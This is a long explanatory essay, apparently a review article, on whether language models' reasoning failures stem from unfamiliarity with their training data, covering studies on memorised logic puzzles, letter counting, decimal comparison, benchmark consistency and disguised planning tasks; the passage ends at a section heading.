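A model that memorises its training problems may still have learned something else. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* using Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ada says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." The only consistent answer is that Ada is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says, "We are of different kinds," then Ada is the knave and Ben is the knight.

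Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight people. They then made small changes like the one to Ben's statement and recalculated the answers. Their memorisation score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after such a change. On training puzzles with eight people, it reached about 50 percent. Changing a statement lowered accuracy more than rewording the puzzle did. When they redefined knights as liars and knaves as truthful, which swaps only the labels, the models solved almost none of the puzzles.

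Yet the models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, giving it only the answers. It then solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. Random guessing would get one in 256 right, and there are around 10<sup>24</sup> such puzzles, so neither guessing nor memorisation can explain that score.

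During training, the memorisation score rose, but so did the share of correctly solved puzzles that the models could still solve after a change. Both can rise together. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 5 of those after a change. Its memorisation score is 15 percent because it solved 15 of the 100 only in their original form. If it later solves all 100 and still solves 50 after a change, the score rises to 50 percent, but the share it still solves has also doubled, from 25 to 50 percent.

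The improvement was uneven. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with fully worked solutions, GPT-4o mini sometimes got stuck on two-person puzzles, listing assumptions and contradictions over and over. Bhatia's network also had trouble with some of the easiest cases after training on hard ones.

### Procedures in ordinary training data

Fine-tuning experiments don't show how models use the much larger body of text from pre-training. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. It estimated how much each of five million documents sampled from the pre-training data had influenced the models' answers to 80 questions. Half the questions were factual, and half required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

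The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. This is infeasible for five million documents, so Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the effect from how training on the document and on the answer would each change the model's weights. As a partial check, they removed examples the method rated as influential from a smaller fine-tuning set, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

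The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Many of these documents explained a method or contained code that carried it out.

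This is good evidence against the idea that the models only look up stored answers. It does not show that they don't depend on their training data, because a model can learn a method from documents only if the documents contain it. A model that uses general procedures could still do badly on a procedure that is rare in its training data. Ruis and colleagues also chose kinds of mathematics that the models could already do at least 80 percent of the time, so their results explain successes better than failures.

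*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests the value of procedures by changing how models are trained. Models first trained on abstract, structured data with no factual content then learned better from ordinary language, code and mathematics. Practice with procedures can therefore help even when its content has little in common with the later training data.

### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

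In all the fine-tuning experiments above, the models learned by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results instead, but critics argue that it mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce occasionally. They point out that when both models get many attempts at each problem, the trained model's advantage over the original tends to shrink.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using a task much like DataAlchemy. They taught Llama 3.1 8B functions that change strings, with uninformative names such as "func_16". They then hid the definitions and asked the model for the result of applying one function after another.

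Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. After reinforcement learning on pairs, however, it solved 30 percent of problems with three functions and 15 percent of those with four, up from almost none, though it had practised neither. It did not generalise this way when it instead learned by imitating its own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning. The skill learned through reinforcement learning also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model already knew the basic operations. Critics cite cases where the trained model's advantage over the original shrinks as both get more attempts. Yuan and colleagues point out that these are problems the original model could already solve fairly often. On harder combinations, the advantage remained even with many attempts.

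Llama's pre-training data is not fully known, so it may have contained similar problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this uncertainty by pre-training a network on symbol-rewriting problems from a known distribution. When they then rewarded it only for correct final answers, it learned to solve new problems that the pre-trained network rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first but then levelled off. This matters for interpreting DataAlchemy because it shows that even a network trained on narrow, artificial data can learn to solve problems that imitation alone did not teach it to solve.

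The results in *OMEGA* (2025) are less encouraging. Reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69 percent, but the models mostly failed when a problem needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues also found that practising skills separately was not enough. In *OMEGA*, accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

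*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their result. Its model already knew the individual steps, but it made no progress in reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five parts together unless its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Llama may have already seen many nested function calls in ordinary code, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. If so, reinforcement learning can greatly extend a model's ability to combine steps, but only if earlier training data has given the model some of that ability.

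The structure of a problem also affects what a model learns to combine. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and sorted the solutions by shape. An expression such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) has two balanced halves, while *a* − (*b* ÷ (*c* + *d*)) nests each step further to the right. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers, as well as shapes that were missing from training. They learned balanced shapes first and remained weak on those nested to the right, even compared with other shapes of equal depth. A plausible reason is that a model writing from left to right must commit to *a* before working out the rest. The weakness would then depend on the structure of the problem as well as on how familiar the shape was from training.

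Reinforcement learning can also produce narrow habits. In *Let's teach an LLM to play a game*, Brand (2026), an economist, used it to teach Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 model the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. During training, the target was always the second peg. The model also learned easier puzzles it had not practised, but it did much worse than before training when the target was the first peg, even though changing the target only relabels the pegs and keeps the logic the same. With the third peg as the target, some runs improved greatly, and Brand has no explanation for the difference. This was a side project with one small model, so it is a reason to be wary of narrow training but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

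### Learning from familiar-looking solutions

Familiarity also affects how well a model learns from an example. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small models on solutions to competition mathematics problems. Some were correct solutions written by people. A stronger model wrote the others, including a set in which every final answer was wrong.

Google's Gemma 2 2B scored 23 percent on new problems after training on the stronger model's solutions, compared with 17 percent after training on the human ones. Even training on the set with wrong final answers worked better than training on the correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues give two reasons: many of the wrong solutions contained mostly valid steps, and the text was closer to what Gemma would have written. To test the second reason, they had a language model paraphrase the human solutions. Training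 on the paraphrases worked better than training on the originals, though the mathematics was meant to be the same.

Correctness still mattered on Countdown, where Gemma reached 36 percent after training on correct solutions and 16 percent after training on incorrect ones. "Distribution" also has a slightly different meaning here, because Chandra and colleagues compared the solutions with the model's own output, not its original training data. Still, changing the wording without changing the logic can affect what a model learns as well as what it answers.

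### Do small models stand in for large ones?

The main objection to DataAlchemy is that a tiny network trained on one artificial task may be poor evidence of how a large model trained on widely varied text behaves. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests on networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and found the same pattern, which shows that size alone does not solve the problem. But the larger networks learned from the same narrow data, so these tests don't show whether more varied data would.

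They also fine-tuned two large pre-trained models, Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, on the letter strings:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Practised type of problem | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of practised instructions | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.1% | 0.2% |

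The fine-tuning may have caused these failures. It ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples of a single narrow task. That much repetition could teach a model to ignore instructions it would otherwise have followed, as may have happened when Brand's model got worse at reaching the first peg. A fairer test of the original models would skip the fine-tuning and explain "rotate" and "shift" in plain words. The models might well do better, given how well o3-mini handled shift ciphers, which use the same kind of operation.

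More varied training data also helped in the controlled experiments. Zhao and colleagues' models handled new lengths better when the packing of the training text exposed them to more than one length. A model trained on much of the internet has seen strings of every ordinary length and instructions in many combinations. Far fewer problems are therefore unfamiliar to it in the ways that made the small networks fail.

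GPT-4's varied training data did not remove the effect. The model's scores in base 9 were far below those in base 10, though still far above the zeros in DataAlchemy. The small models seem to be a better guide to the kind of error than to its size.

Brand suggests a way to study how large models handle unfamiliar problems without knowing their pre-training data. The experimenter finds a task the model does badly, trains the model only on a different task, and checks whether it improves on the first. This can show how far the new training carries over, but not whether the first task was absent from pre-training.

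## Which failures belong to one puzzle, and which are general?

Zhao and colleagues knew exactly what their small networks had been trained on, which made the failures fairly easy to interpret. When a commercial chatbot gets an easy question wrong, outsiders see little more than the answer, and very different causes can produce the same wrong answer.

| Possible cause | What goes wrong | A simple check |
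|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The model receives chunks of words instead of letters | Ask it to spell the word out first |
| Ambiguous wording | The model answers another reading of the question | State the intended reading |
| Faulty answer key or format | The grader rejects a correct answer | Read the answers by hand |
| Weak image perception | The model misreads the picture | Describe the picture in words |
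| Random slip | The model gets this run wrong but usually succeeds | Ask again several times |
| Familiar pattern | The model answers a better-known question | Keep the logic but remove the resemblance |

Faulty questions are common, and the failures they cause have nothing to do with reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of easy questions built at Google DeepMind. The questions came in families, each with an original prompt and several variants meant to keep its logic. In 251 families, most of the people who tried the original solved it, but a closer audit led the researchers to discard 115 of those families. Some prompts were ambiguous, some reference answers were wrong, and some variants had changed the task. A wrong format also probably explains why o3-mini did badly on shift ciphers with one of the prompts.

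### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, many models answered "two" when asked how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives the usual explanation, that the model never receives the letters. GPT-4o's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", and the network receives a number for each piece. To count correctly, the network must have learned that "raw" contains one *r* and "berry" contains two.

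A word's spelling is also hard to learn because a capital letter or a leading space can change its tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists ways to write "strawberry" that use 22 different tokens in all. The first remedies fit this explanation. GPT-4o gave the right answer when the user asked it to list the letters before counting them, and a preview of o1 gave the right answer without that instruction after working for about 22 seconds.

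However, researchers dispute that tokens are the main cause. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reasoned that if tokens were the main cause, models should improve when given a word as single letters. They tested this on 500 words and found no noticeable benefit, and some models did worse. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82.4 percent to nearly 100 when it wrote out its reasoning, although it still received ordinary tokens.

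Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words. Errors had almost no correlation with how common a word was (−0.05 to 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1), but a much stronger correlation with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). When a letter appeared twice, it made little difference whether both copies were in the same token. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is the counting itself.

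This is evidence against a simple version of the distribution hypothesis, in which models miscount rare words more often than common ones. But models could still favor familiar answers, a possibility Fu and colleagues mention. Most letters occur in a word once or not at all, so "one" is a more familiar count than "three", and the models mostly guessed too low when letters were repeated. Repeated letters make the counting harder and the answer less familiar, so these data can't separate the two effects.

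Newer evidence that tokens matter comes from Rabe and colleagues, who trained pairs of small networks from scratch on the same text. In one network of each pair, they added information about each token's spelling to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. For the largest pair, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6 to 27.4 percent. Neither network could reverse a word, and both kept producing its ordinary spelling.

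This result is compatible with Xu and Ma's. Their models were trained on ordinary tokens, so they may not have learned to use single letters for counting, even though they could still classify a film review as positive or negative when it was spelled out letter by letter. Tokens probably make the letters harder to recover, and counting them is a further difficulty. How much each contributes is unsettled.

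Training can repair the error, but only partly. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), Conde, Martínez and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4o, each to count a different letter, and tested them on 7,790 words left out of the training. These are the error rates:

| Model | Counting *r* | Counting *a* | Counting *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
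| Fine-tuned on *r* | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Fine-tuned on *a* | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on *m* | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many *r*s each token contains. That alone would not explain why it also got better at counting *m*s, so it must have learned something more general too. But a model with a complete method for counting letters would also have improved on *a*s, and Conde and colleagues do not explain why this one didn't.

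Xu and Ma found even less carry-over to other kinds of questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 to count how often a letter occurs, which raised its accuracy from 34.6 to 70.4 percent. But the model got worse at giving a word's length, where accuracy fell from 74.6 to 64.4 percent, and at counting a word's distinct letters, where it fell from 57.8 to 35.0 percent.

By late 2025, leading chatbots answered the original strawberry question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues could still make them fail with misspelled or invented words. The researchers found these few examples by deliberately searching for errors, so the examples don't show how often the chatbots fail. They suspect that developers had trained the models on the original question, though failures can also disappear for other reasons.

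### Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

Another well-known error is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Number Cookbook* (2024) treats it as part of a wider weakness in handling numbers, which also includes mistakes in adding simple fractions. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model compares the last tokens and picks 9.11 because 11 is larger than 9.

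In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a small Qwen model wrote out almost exactly this reasoning. Comparing 9.11 with 9.8, it wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The chain of thought didn't help because it contained the mistake. But the example doesn't show that tokens were responsible. Children, who don't read in tokens, make the same mistake when they are new to decimals. The model could also have been following a familiar pattern, since 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and numbered sections.

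If the model gets 9.8 and 9.11 wrong because it reads the digits after the point as a whole number, it should make the same error with other pairs in which the smaller number has more digits after the point. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25. The model got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong in at least 95 percent of runs when the prompt was laid out as a chat or as a question and answer, but got them right every time in a plainer layout. Sandoval ran each layout a thousand times, but set the model to choose the most probable token at every step, so the repeats add little to a single run.

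Sandoval then corrected the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 by copying attention patterns from the successful layout into the failing one, at layer 10 of the model's 32. Attention patterns control how much the network draws on each earlier token. The repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair that produced the error.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) proposes a third explanation, that models have separate pathways for describing a procedure and for carrying it out, and that next-token prediction does not connect them. Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9, yet it could describe the correct method and applied it to the same two numbers when giving a lesson. The lesson shows that the model had the ability but failed to use it when asked directly. It doesn't show that separate pathways were the reason, since Llama's result also changed with the layout of the prompt. No single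 mechanism accounts for all these observations.

Letting the model use a tool is a more reliable fix. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* trains models to run code, which can compare any two decimals. Xu and Ma found that coding models failed to count letters when they answered directly, but could write Python programs that counted them perfectly. A tool works on a wide range of variants, but it doesn't fix the model's own weakness.

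### How to tell a narrow failure from a general one

The easiest way to test whether a failure belongs to one puzzle is to reword the question. Llama's trouble comparing 9.8 and 9.11 disappeared when the question had a plainer layout, which suggests that the failure was specific to that puzzle. But models still did badly at counting letters when Xu and Ma tried four paraphrases and a version improved by Anthropic's prompt-writing tool.

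Looking for the same failure in unrelated tasks that share a structure is more informative. GPT-4 did worse on rare ciphers, acronyms made from second letters and sums in base 9 than on the common versions of these tasks. The three tasks have little in common except that each is a rare version of a familiar one, so the pattern is good evidence that the failures follow the training data. That letter counting and decimal comparison seem equally easy to a person is not evidence that models fail at both for the same reason.

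Comparing model families can rule out a quirk of one company's training. Models from Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI had trouble with repeated letters. But many models can also fail on the same question because of something peculiar to that question. In one family of spatial problems in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced 11.

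Running the same prompt several times separates occasional slips from stable errors. A model that fails once in six attempts can evidently do the task, while six failures suggest that something about the prompt causes the error. This method requires some randomness in the runs, which Sandoval's lacked.

Testing a repair on variants left out of the training better shows how general the repair is. Fine-tuning GPT-4o to count the letter *r* also helped it count *m*, so its failures on the two letters had some cause in common, but the training barely helped it count *a*. If Conde and colleagues had tested only new words containing *r*, the repair would have looked complete.

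A failure can be general without depending on how common the input is in the training data. Models from several companies miscounted letters in thousands of words, but they did hardly worse on rare words than on common ones.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) classify failures differently in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and affect many tasks, such as interference, where earlier information disrupts the recall of a later update. Application-specific failures affect a particular domain, such as working out what another person believes. In a robustness failure, a minor change to the question changes the result, as when a model gives contradictory moral judgements on reworded versions of a dilemma. A failure can belong to more than one category. Sensitivity to the order of information, for example, is fundamental in origin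 and also makes a model less robust.

These categories describe where a failure appears, but they don't settle whether it follows the training data. Llama's error with 9.8 and 9.11 and GPT-4's drop in base 9 would both be robustness failures, although the first affected very few number pairs and the second was part of a broad pattern. The "fundamental" label also includes a claim about the cause, so Song and colleagues would have to take a side in the dispute over tokens to apply it to letter counting.

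### Humanity's First Exam: unreliable or unable?

*Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, tests how consistently models answer easy questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The prompts in a family differ in names, order or layout, and may have different answers, but are meant to be equally hard.

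Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models and calculated several scores:

- **pass@1** is the share of single runs that are correct.
- **Family pass@4** is the probability of at least one correct answer when four runs are drawn for each of the four prompts, making 16 in all.
- **Family pass^4** is the probability that all 16 are correct.

Suppose a model answers three of a family's four prompts correctly on all six runs and the fourth on five of six. It has 23 correct answers out of 24, so its pass@1 is 95.8 percent, and its family pass@4 is 100 percent. Its family pass^4 is only 33.3 percent, because all 16 answers must be correct when four of the six runs are drawn for each prompt. That happens only if the wrong run is one of the two left out for the fourth prompt, which has a 2/6 chance.

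The top five models scored between 96 and 98 percent on single runs and 100 percent on family pass@4. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. People who answered the original prompts once, without tools, got 90.8 percent right, so the models' single-run scores are not low by human standards. The human testers did not try the variants or repeat any prompt, so their consistency is unknown.

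Kelly and colleagues argue that the leading models rarely lack the ability these questions need. The distribution of errors within families supports this. For each of the top 12 models, in between 61 and 85 percent of the families with any error, the model made errors on just one prompt and solved the other three on all six runs. A perfect family pass@4 is only weak evidence, because a model can reach it while failing one of the four prompts every time.

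A calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon supports the same conclusion. Its chance of answering a single prompt correctly in all four runs averaged 93.8 percent. If errors on the four prompts of a family were independent, its chance of getting every run right on all four (family pass^4) would be 0.938<sup>4</sup>, or 77.4 percent. If the model lacked whole abilities, its errors would cluster in the same families, and the score could be as high as 93.8 percent. The actual score was 80.5 percent, much closer to the score expected if errors were independent.

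An unreliable model can still fail consistently. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs. GPT-6.2 Astra was especially consistent, scoring 97.8 percent on single runs and only 97.9 percent when one success in four was enough. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70 percent of families instead of 92.4 percent. It could do the type of task, but it failed a few particular prompts almost every time. The human testers saw only the originals, so some of those variants may have been harder.

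Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73 percent to misreading an image, most often a position, a direction or the number of objects. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, gave nearly the same share. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high helped little on visual tasks, where its family pass^4 rose from 66.8 to 69.9 percent, but on mathematical and symbolic tasks the score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent.

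The models also struggled with different kinds of questions than people did. Among the questions first written for the benchmark, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found counting objects and reading text in pictures comparatively easy. This is the jagged pattern again, but poor vision can explain much of it, even if the models don't depend on familiar reasoning.

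These error rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one of a panel of earlier models fail. Nearly all the models in the final test came out later than the panel models, and still had trouble with some of the prompts.

In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. Altered classic puzzles are designed to expose this error. Familiar material could have influenced more of the wrong answers, because the classification records how an answer went wrong but not always why. For instance, if a model reported five fingers on a drawing of a six-fingered hand, that could count as a visual error even if the model had relied on what hands usually look like.

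## Why do specific failures disappear in newer models?

Leading chatbots now count the *r*s in "strawberry" correctly, and o1 had no trouble with the second-letter acronyms that GPT-4 got wrong. Developers usually change the training data, network size, training method and surrounding software between models, and they publish little about any of these. So it is hard to know which change removed a particular failure. But each possible cause should affect the answers to other questions differently, and researchers can test for some of these causes.

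### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What changed | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | The test questions got into the training data | The model does better on the published questions than on new ones of the same kind |
| Benchmark-targeted training | The developer trained the model on material made to resemble the test, without its actual questions | New questions in the same style improve too, but other tests of the same skill improve less |
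| Broader data | The model happened to see more problems of this type | The type improves wherever it occurs, while rare types stay weak |
| Scale | The network or its training became larger | Many unrelated tasks improve together |
| Longer reasoning | The model writes more working before it answers | The failure returns when the user switches the working off |
| Tools | The model can run code | The failure returns when the user takes the tool away |

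Several of these causes can act together, and targeted training is very hard to tell from broader data. If a new model can count letters, its developer may have generated thousands of letter-counting exercises, or the web may have gained many articles about counting the r's in "strawberry". Either way, the model has trained on the same type of problem, and its answers would look much the same. Leaked answers are easier to detect, because researchers can keep some questions private or rewrite the published ones.

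The effect of longer reasoning is easier still to isolate, since some models let the user switch it off. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) compared reasoning settings on 820 problems that combine several skills, such as a river-crossing puzzle with added weight limits. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.17 with a medium amount of reasoning and −0.85 with none, on a scale where one unit is roughly the step from 50 to 73 percent on a question. The model's weights were the same in both settings and the problems had been private until then, so neither new training nor leaked answers can explain the difference. However, switching off reasoning doesn't undo the training that taught the model to use it, so the comparison can't show how much that training contributed.

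Extra computation can also remove failures from an existing model. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test on logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 1 of 300 attempts with a strategy that cost about five cents an attempt. It succeeded in 9 of 30 with a strategy that cost nearly eleven dollars an attempt, though this second figure is rough because 20 of the 30 attempts ended in an error. The more expensive strategy didn't help every model. Grok 4.1 Fast's success rate fell from 5.3 percent to zero.

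### Failures that disappear by chance

A failure can also seem to vanish when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model taking a test of 1,000 questions fails 2 percent of the time on 900 of them and half the time on the other 100. One run yields about 18 failures from the first group and 50 from the second, or 68 in all. A critic collects these 68 questions and later gives them to the same model. The model fails about 25 of them again, nearly all from the second group, and the other 43 look fixed.

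The model's true accuracy was 93.2 percent both times. If the critic had rerun all 1,000 questions, the model would have missed about 43 that it had answered correctly the first time, cancelling out the apparent repairs. Statisticians call this kind of apparent improvement regression to the mean.

The effect is larger with a different model. Suppose a rival is also right 93.2 percent of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. It will fail only about 5 of the critic's 68 questions, so the other 63 will look fixed even though the rival is no better. Benchmark builders often create this problem by keeping the questions that current models get wrong, as Kelly and colleagues did for Humanity's First Exam, their benchmark of easy questions.

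Testing each question several times before collecting it removes most of the illusion within one model. If the critic keeps only questions that the model fails six times in a row, one or two of the 100 unreliable ones will get through by chance. Repeated testing doesn't fix the comparison with the rival model, which may fail just as consistently on different questions. That comparison requires questions chosen without regard to what either model got wrong.

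### The long-tail account

Some researchers and critics expect models to keep failing in new ways however many failures developers fix. According to the long-tail account, a model handles a type of problem once it has seen enough examples of it. A few types are very common and many more are rare, so more data fixes any particular failure, but models still fail on rarer types.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are a million types of problem, and that in the training data the second most common type appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A model masters any type after 100 examples. With 100 million training examples, it masters about 69,000 types, which make up 81 percent of the questions people ask if those questions follow the same proportions as the training data. With a billion examples, it masters about 695,000 types, which make up 97 percent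 of questions. A critic who had saved a random sample of the first model's failures would find that the second model solves about 86 percent of them. But the second model would still not have mastered about 305,000 types, so anyone looking for a failure could still find one.

If this account is right, failures on common types of problem should disappear first. Publicity should speed up a repair, because it puts more examples on the web, but the repair should do little for types that remain rare. Even the strongest models should also make mistakes on new kinds of test. For example, on the easy level of *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark about topological properties such as enclosure, GPT-6 Astra scored 76 percent on reasoning and 82 percent on planning, compared with 94 and nearly 100 percent for people. But without a count of such problems in the training data, we can only assume that they are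 rare, and they might be hard for models for some other reason.

The account would be wrong if models regularly solved types of problem they had hardly seen. Llama did something like this after reinforcement learning, when it combined more functions than it had practised. Errors that persist on common material would also count against the account, and models miscounted letters about as often in common words as in rare ones.

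The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a "type" of problem. A defender of the account can explain a failure by describing the question so narrowly that it becomes rare, or a success by describing it so broadly that it becomes common. This flexibility is one reason critics and enthusiasts disagree about what a fixed failure means. To test the account, someone has to sort problems into types and estimate how common each type is before seeing the results.

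### Mystery Blocksworld, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Blocksworld is a planning task in which a hand moves one block at a time to build given stacks. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. If blocks A and B are on the table, the ordinary way to put A on B is to pick up A and stack it on B. In the disguised version, the solver must "attack" A and then "overcome" A from B. The rule that the hand must be empty before it picks up a block becomes a rule that "Harmony" must be true before an attack. The prompt states all the rules, so only the names are strange.

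In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave models 600 ordinary problems and 600 disguised ones. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34 percent of the ordinary problems and 4 percent of the disguised ones. None of the nine older models they could test on the disguised problems reached 5 percent. Even when the prompt explained what each disguised word stood for, GPT-4 solved only 10 percent.

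Accuracy falls as more of the names in a problem are replaced with meaningless tokens. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested this on 40 Blocksworld problems in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without long reasoning, solved 27 problems with the usual names, 19 with half the names replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. The problems were short, which may be why Qwen did so much better than GPT-4 had on the disguised version. With only 40 problems, the overall fall is more reliable than the exact score at each step.

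OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to improve greatly on the earlier results, solving 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. The disguise had been public for two years by then, so Valmeekam and colleagues made a new one from random strings in case the old one had leaked into the training data. With the new disguise, o1-preview scored 37.3 percent, where earlier models had scored zero. The researchers had also changed the format of the prompt, so the drop from 52.8 percent isn't clear evidence of a leak. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar gap in a second kind of planning problem, where o1-preview solved 94 percent with ordinary names and 52 percent in disguise.

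The logic of the problem still mattered as well. On ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved only 23.6 percent.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 92 percent of ordinary problems but only 18 percent of disguised ones, even when it wrote out its working. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did far better on the disguised problems, although it has less than a tenth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that had scored under 5 percent. QwQ-32B's successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of working. Reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger model did badly on the disguised problems, so writing long working was not enough.

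Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the most demanding comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which has since been updated to include Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, then made disguised versions by replacing every name with a random string. The models had no tools. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the earlier test set. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, is unaffected by the names.

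| Solver | Blocksworld, usual names (of 45) | Blocksworld, random names (of 45) | All domains, usual names (of 360) | All domains, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

When the names changed, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 percent fewer tasks, GPT-5 solved 26 percent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 percent fewer. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with the changed names than with the original ones, which suggests that a difference of a few tasks in one domain can be due to chance.

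Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on disguised tasks doesn't seem to depend on recognising the original domains. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's working and found that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, but never the remaining four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have hurt it much more in those four. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, dropping from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

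Gemini 3.1 Pro still used many more reasoning tokens on disguised tasks, much as o1 had on the rare cipher. Familiarity can explain the extra tokens, but it is harder to explain why accuracy fell only slightly, since the random names were new and the model can't have seen them often. A defender of the long-tail account could reply that planning with meaningless names has become a familiar type of task since 2022, which again raises the problem of how to define a type.

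Comparisons between generations also depend on the prompt. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal tested four kinds of prompt on undisguised problems in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025, since revised with tests of 2026 models). In a domain about scheduling satellites, the eight models together solved 57 percent of problems when the prompt used a formal planning language and an example, but 3 percent when it used plain English and no example. A researcher who tested an old model with one prompt and a new model with the other could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for progress. Corrêa and colleagues avoided this by giving all their models the same kind of prompt, with examples and a list of common mistakes.

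### SimpleBench overtakes its human baseline

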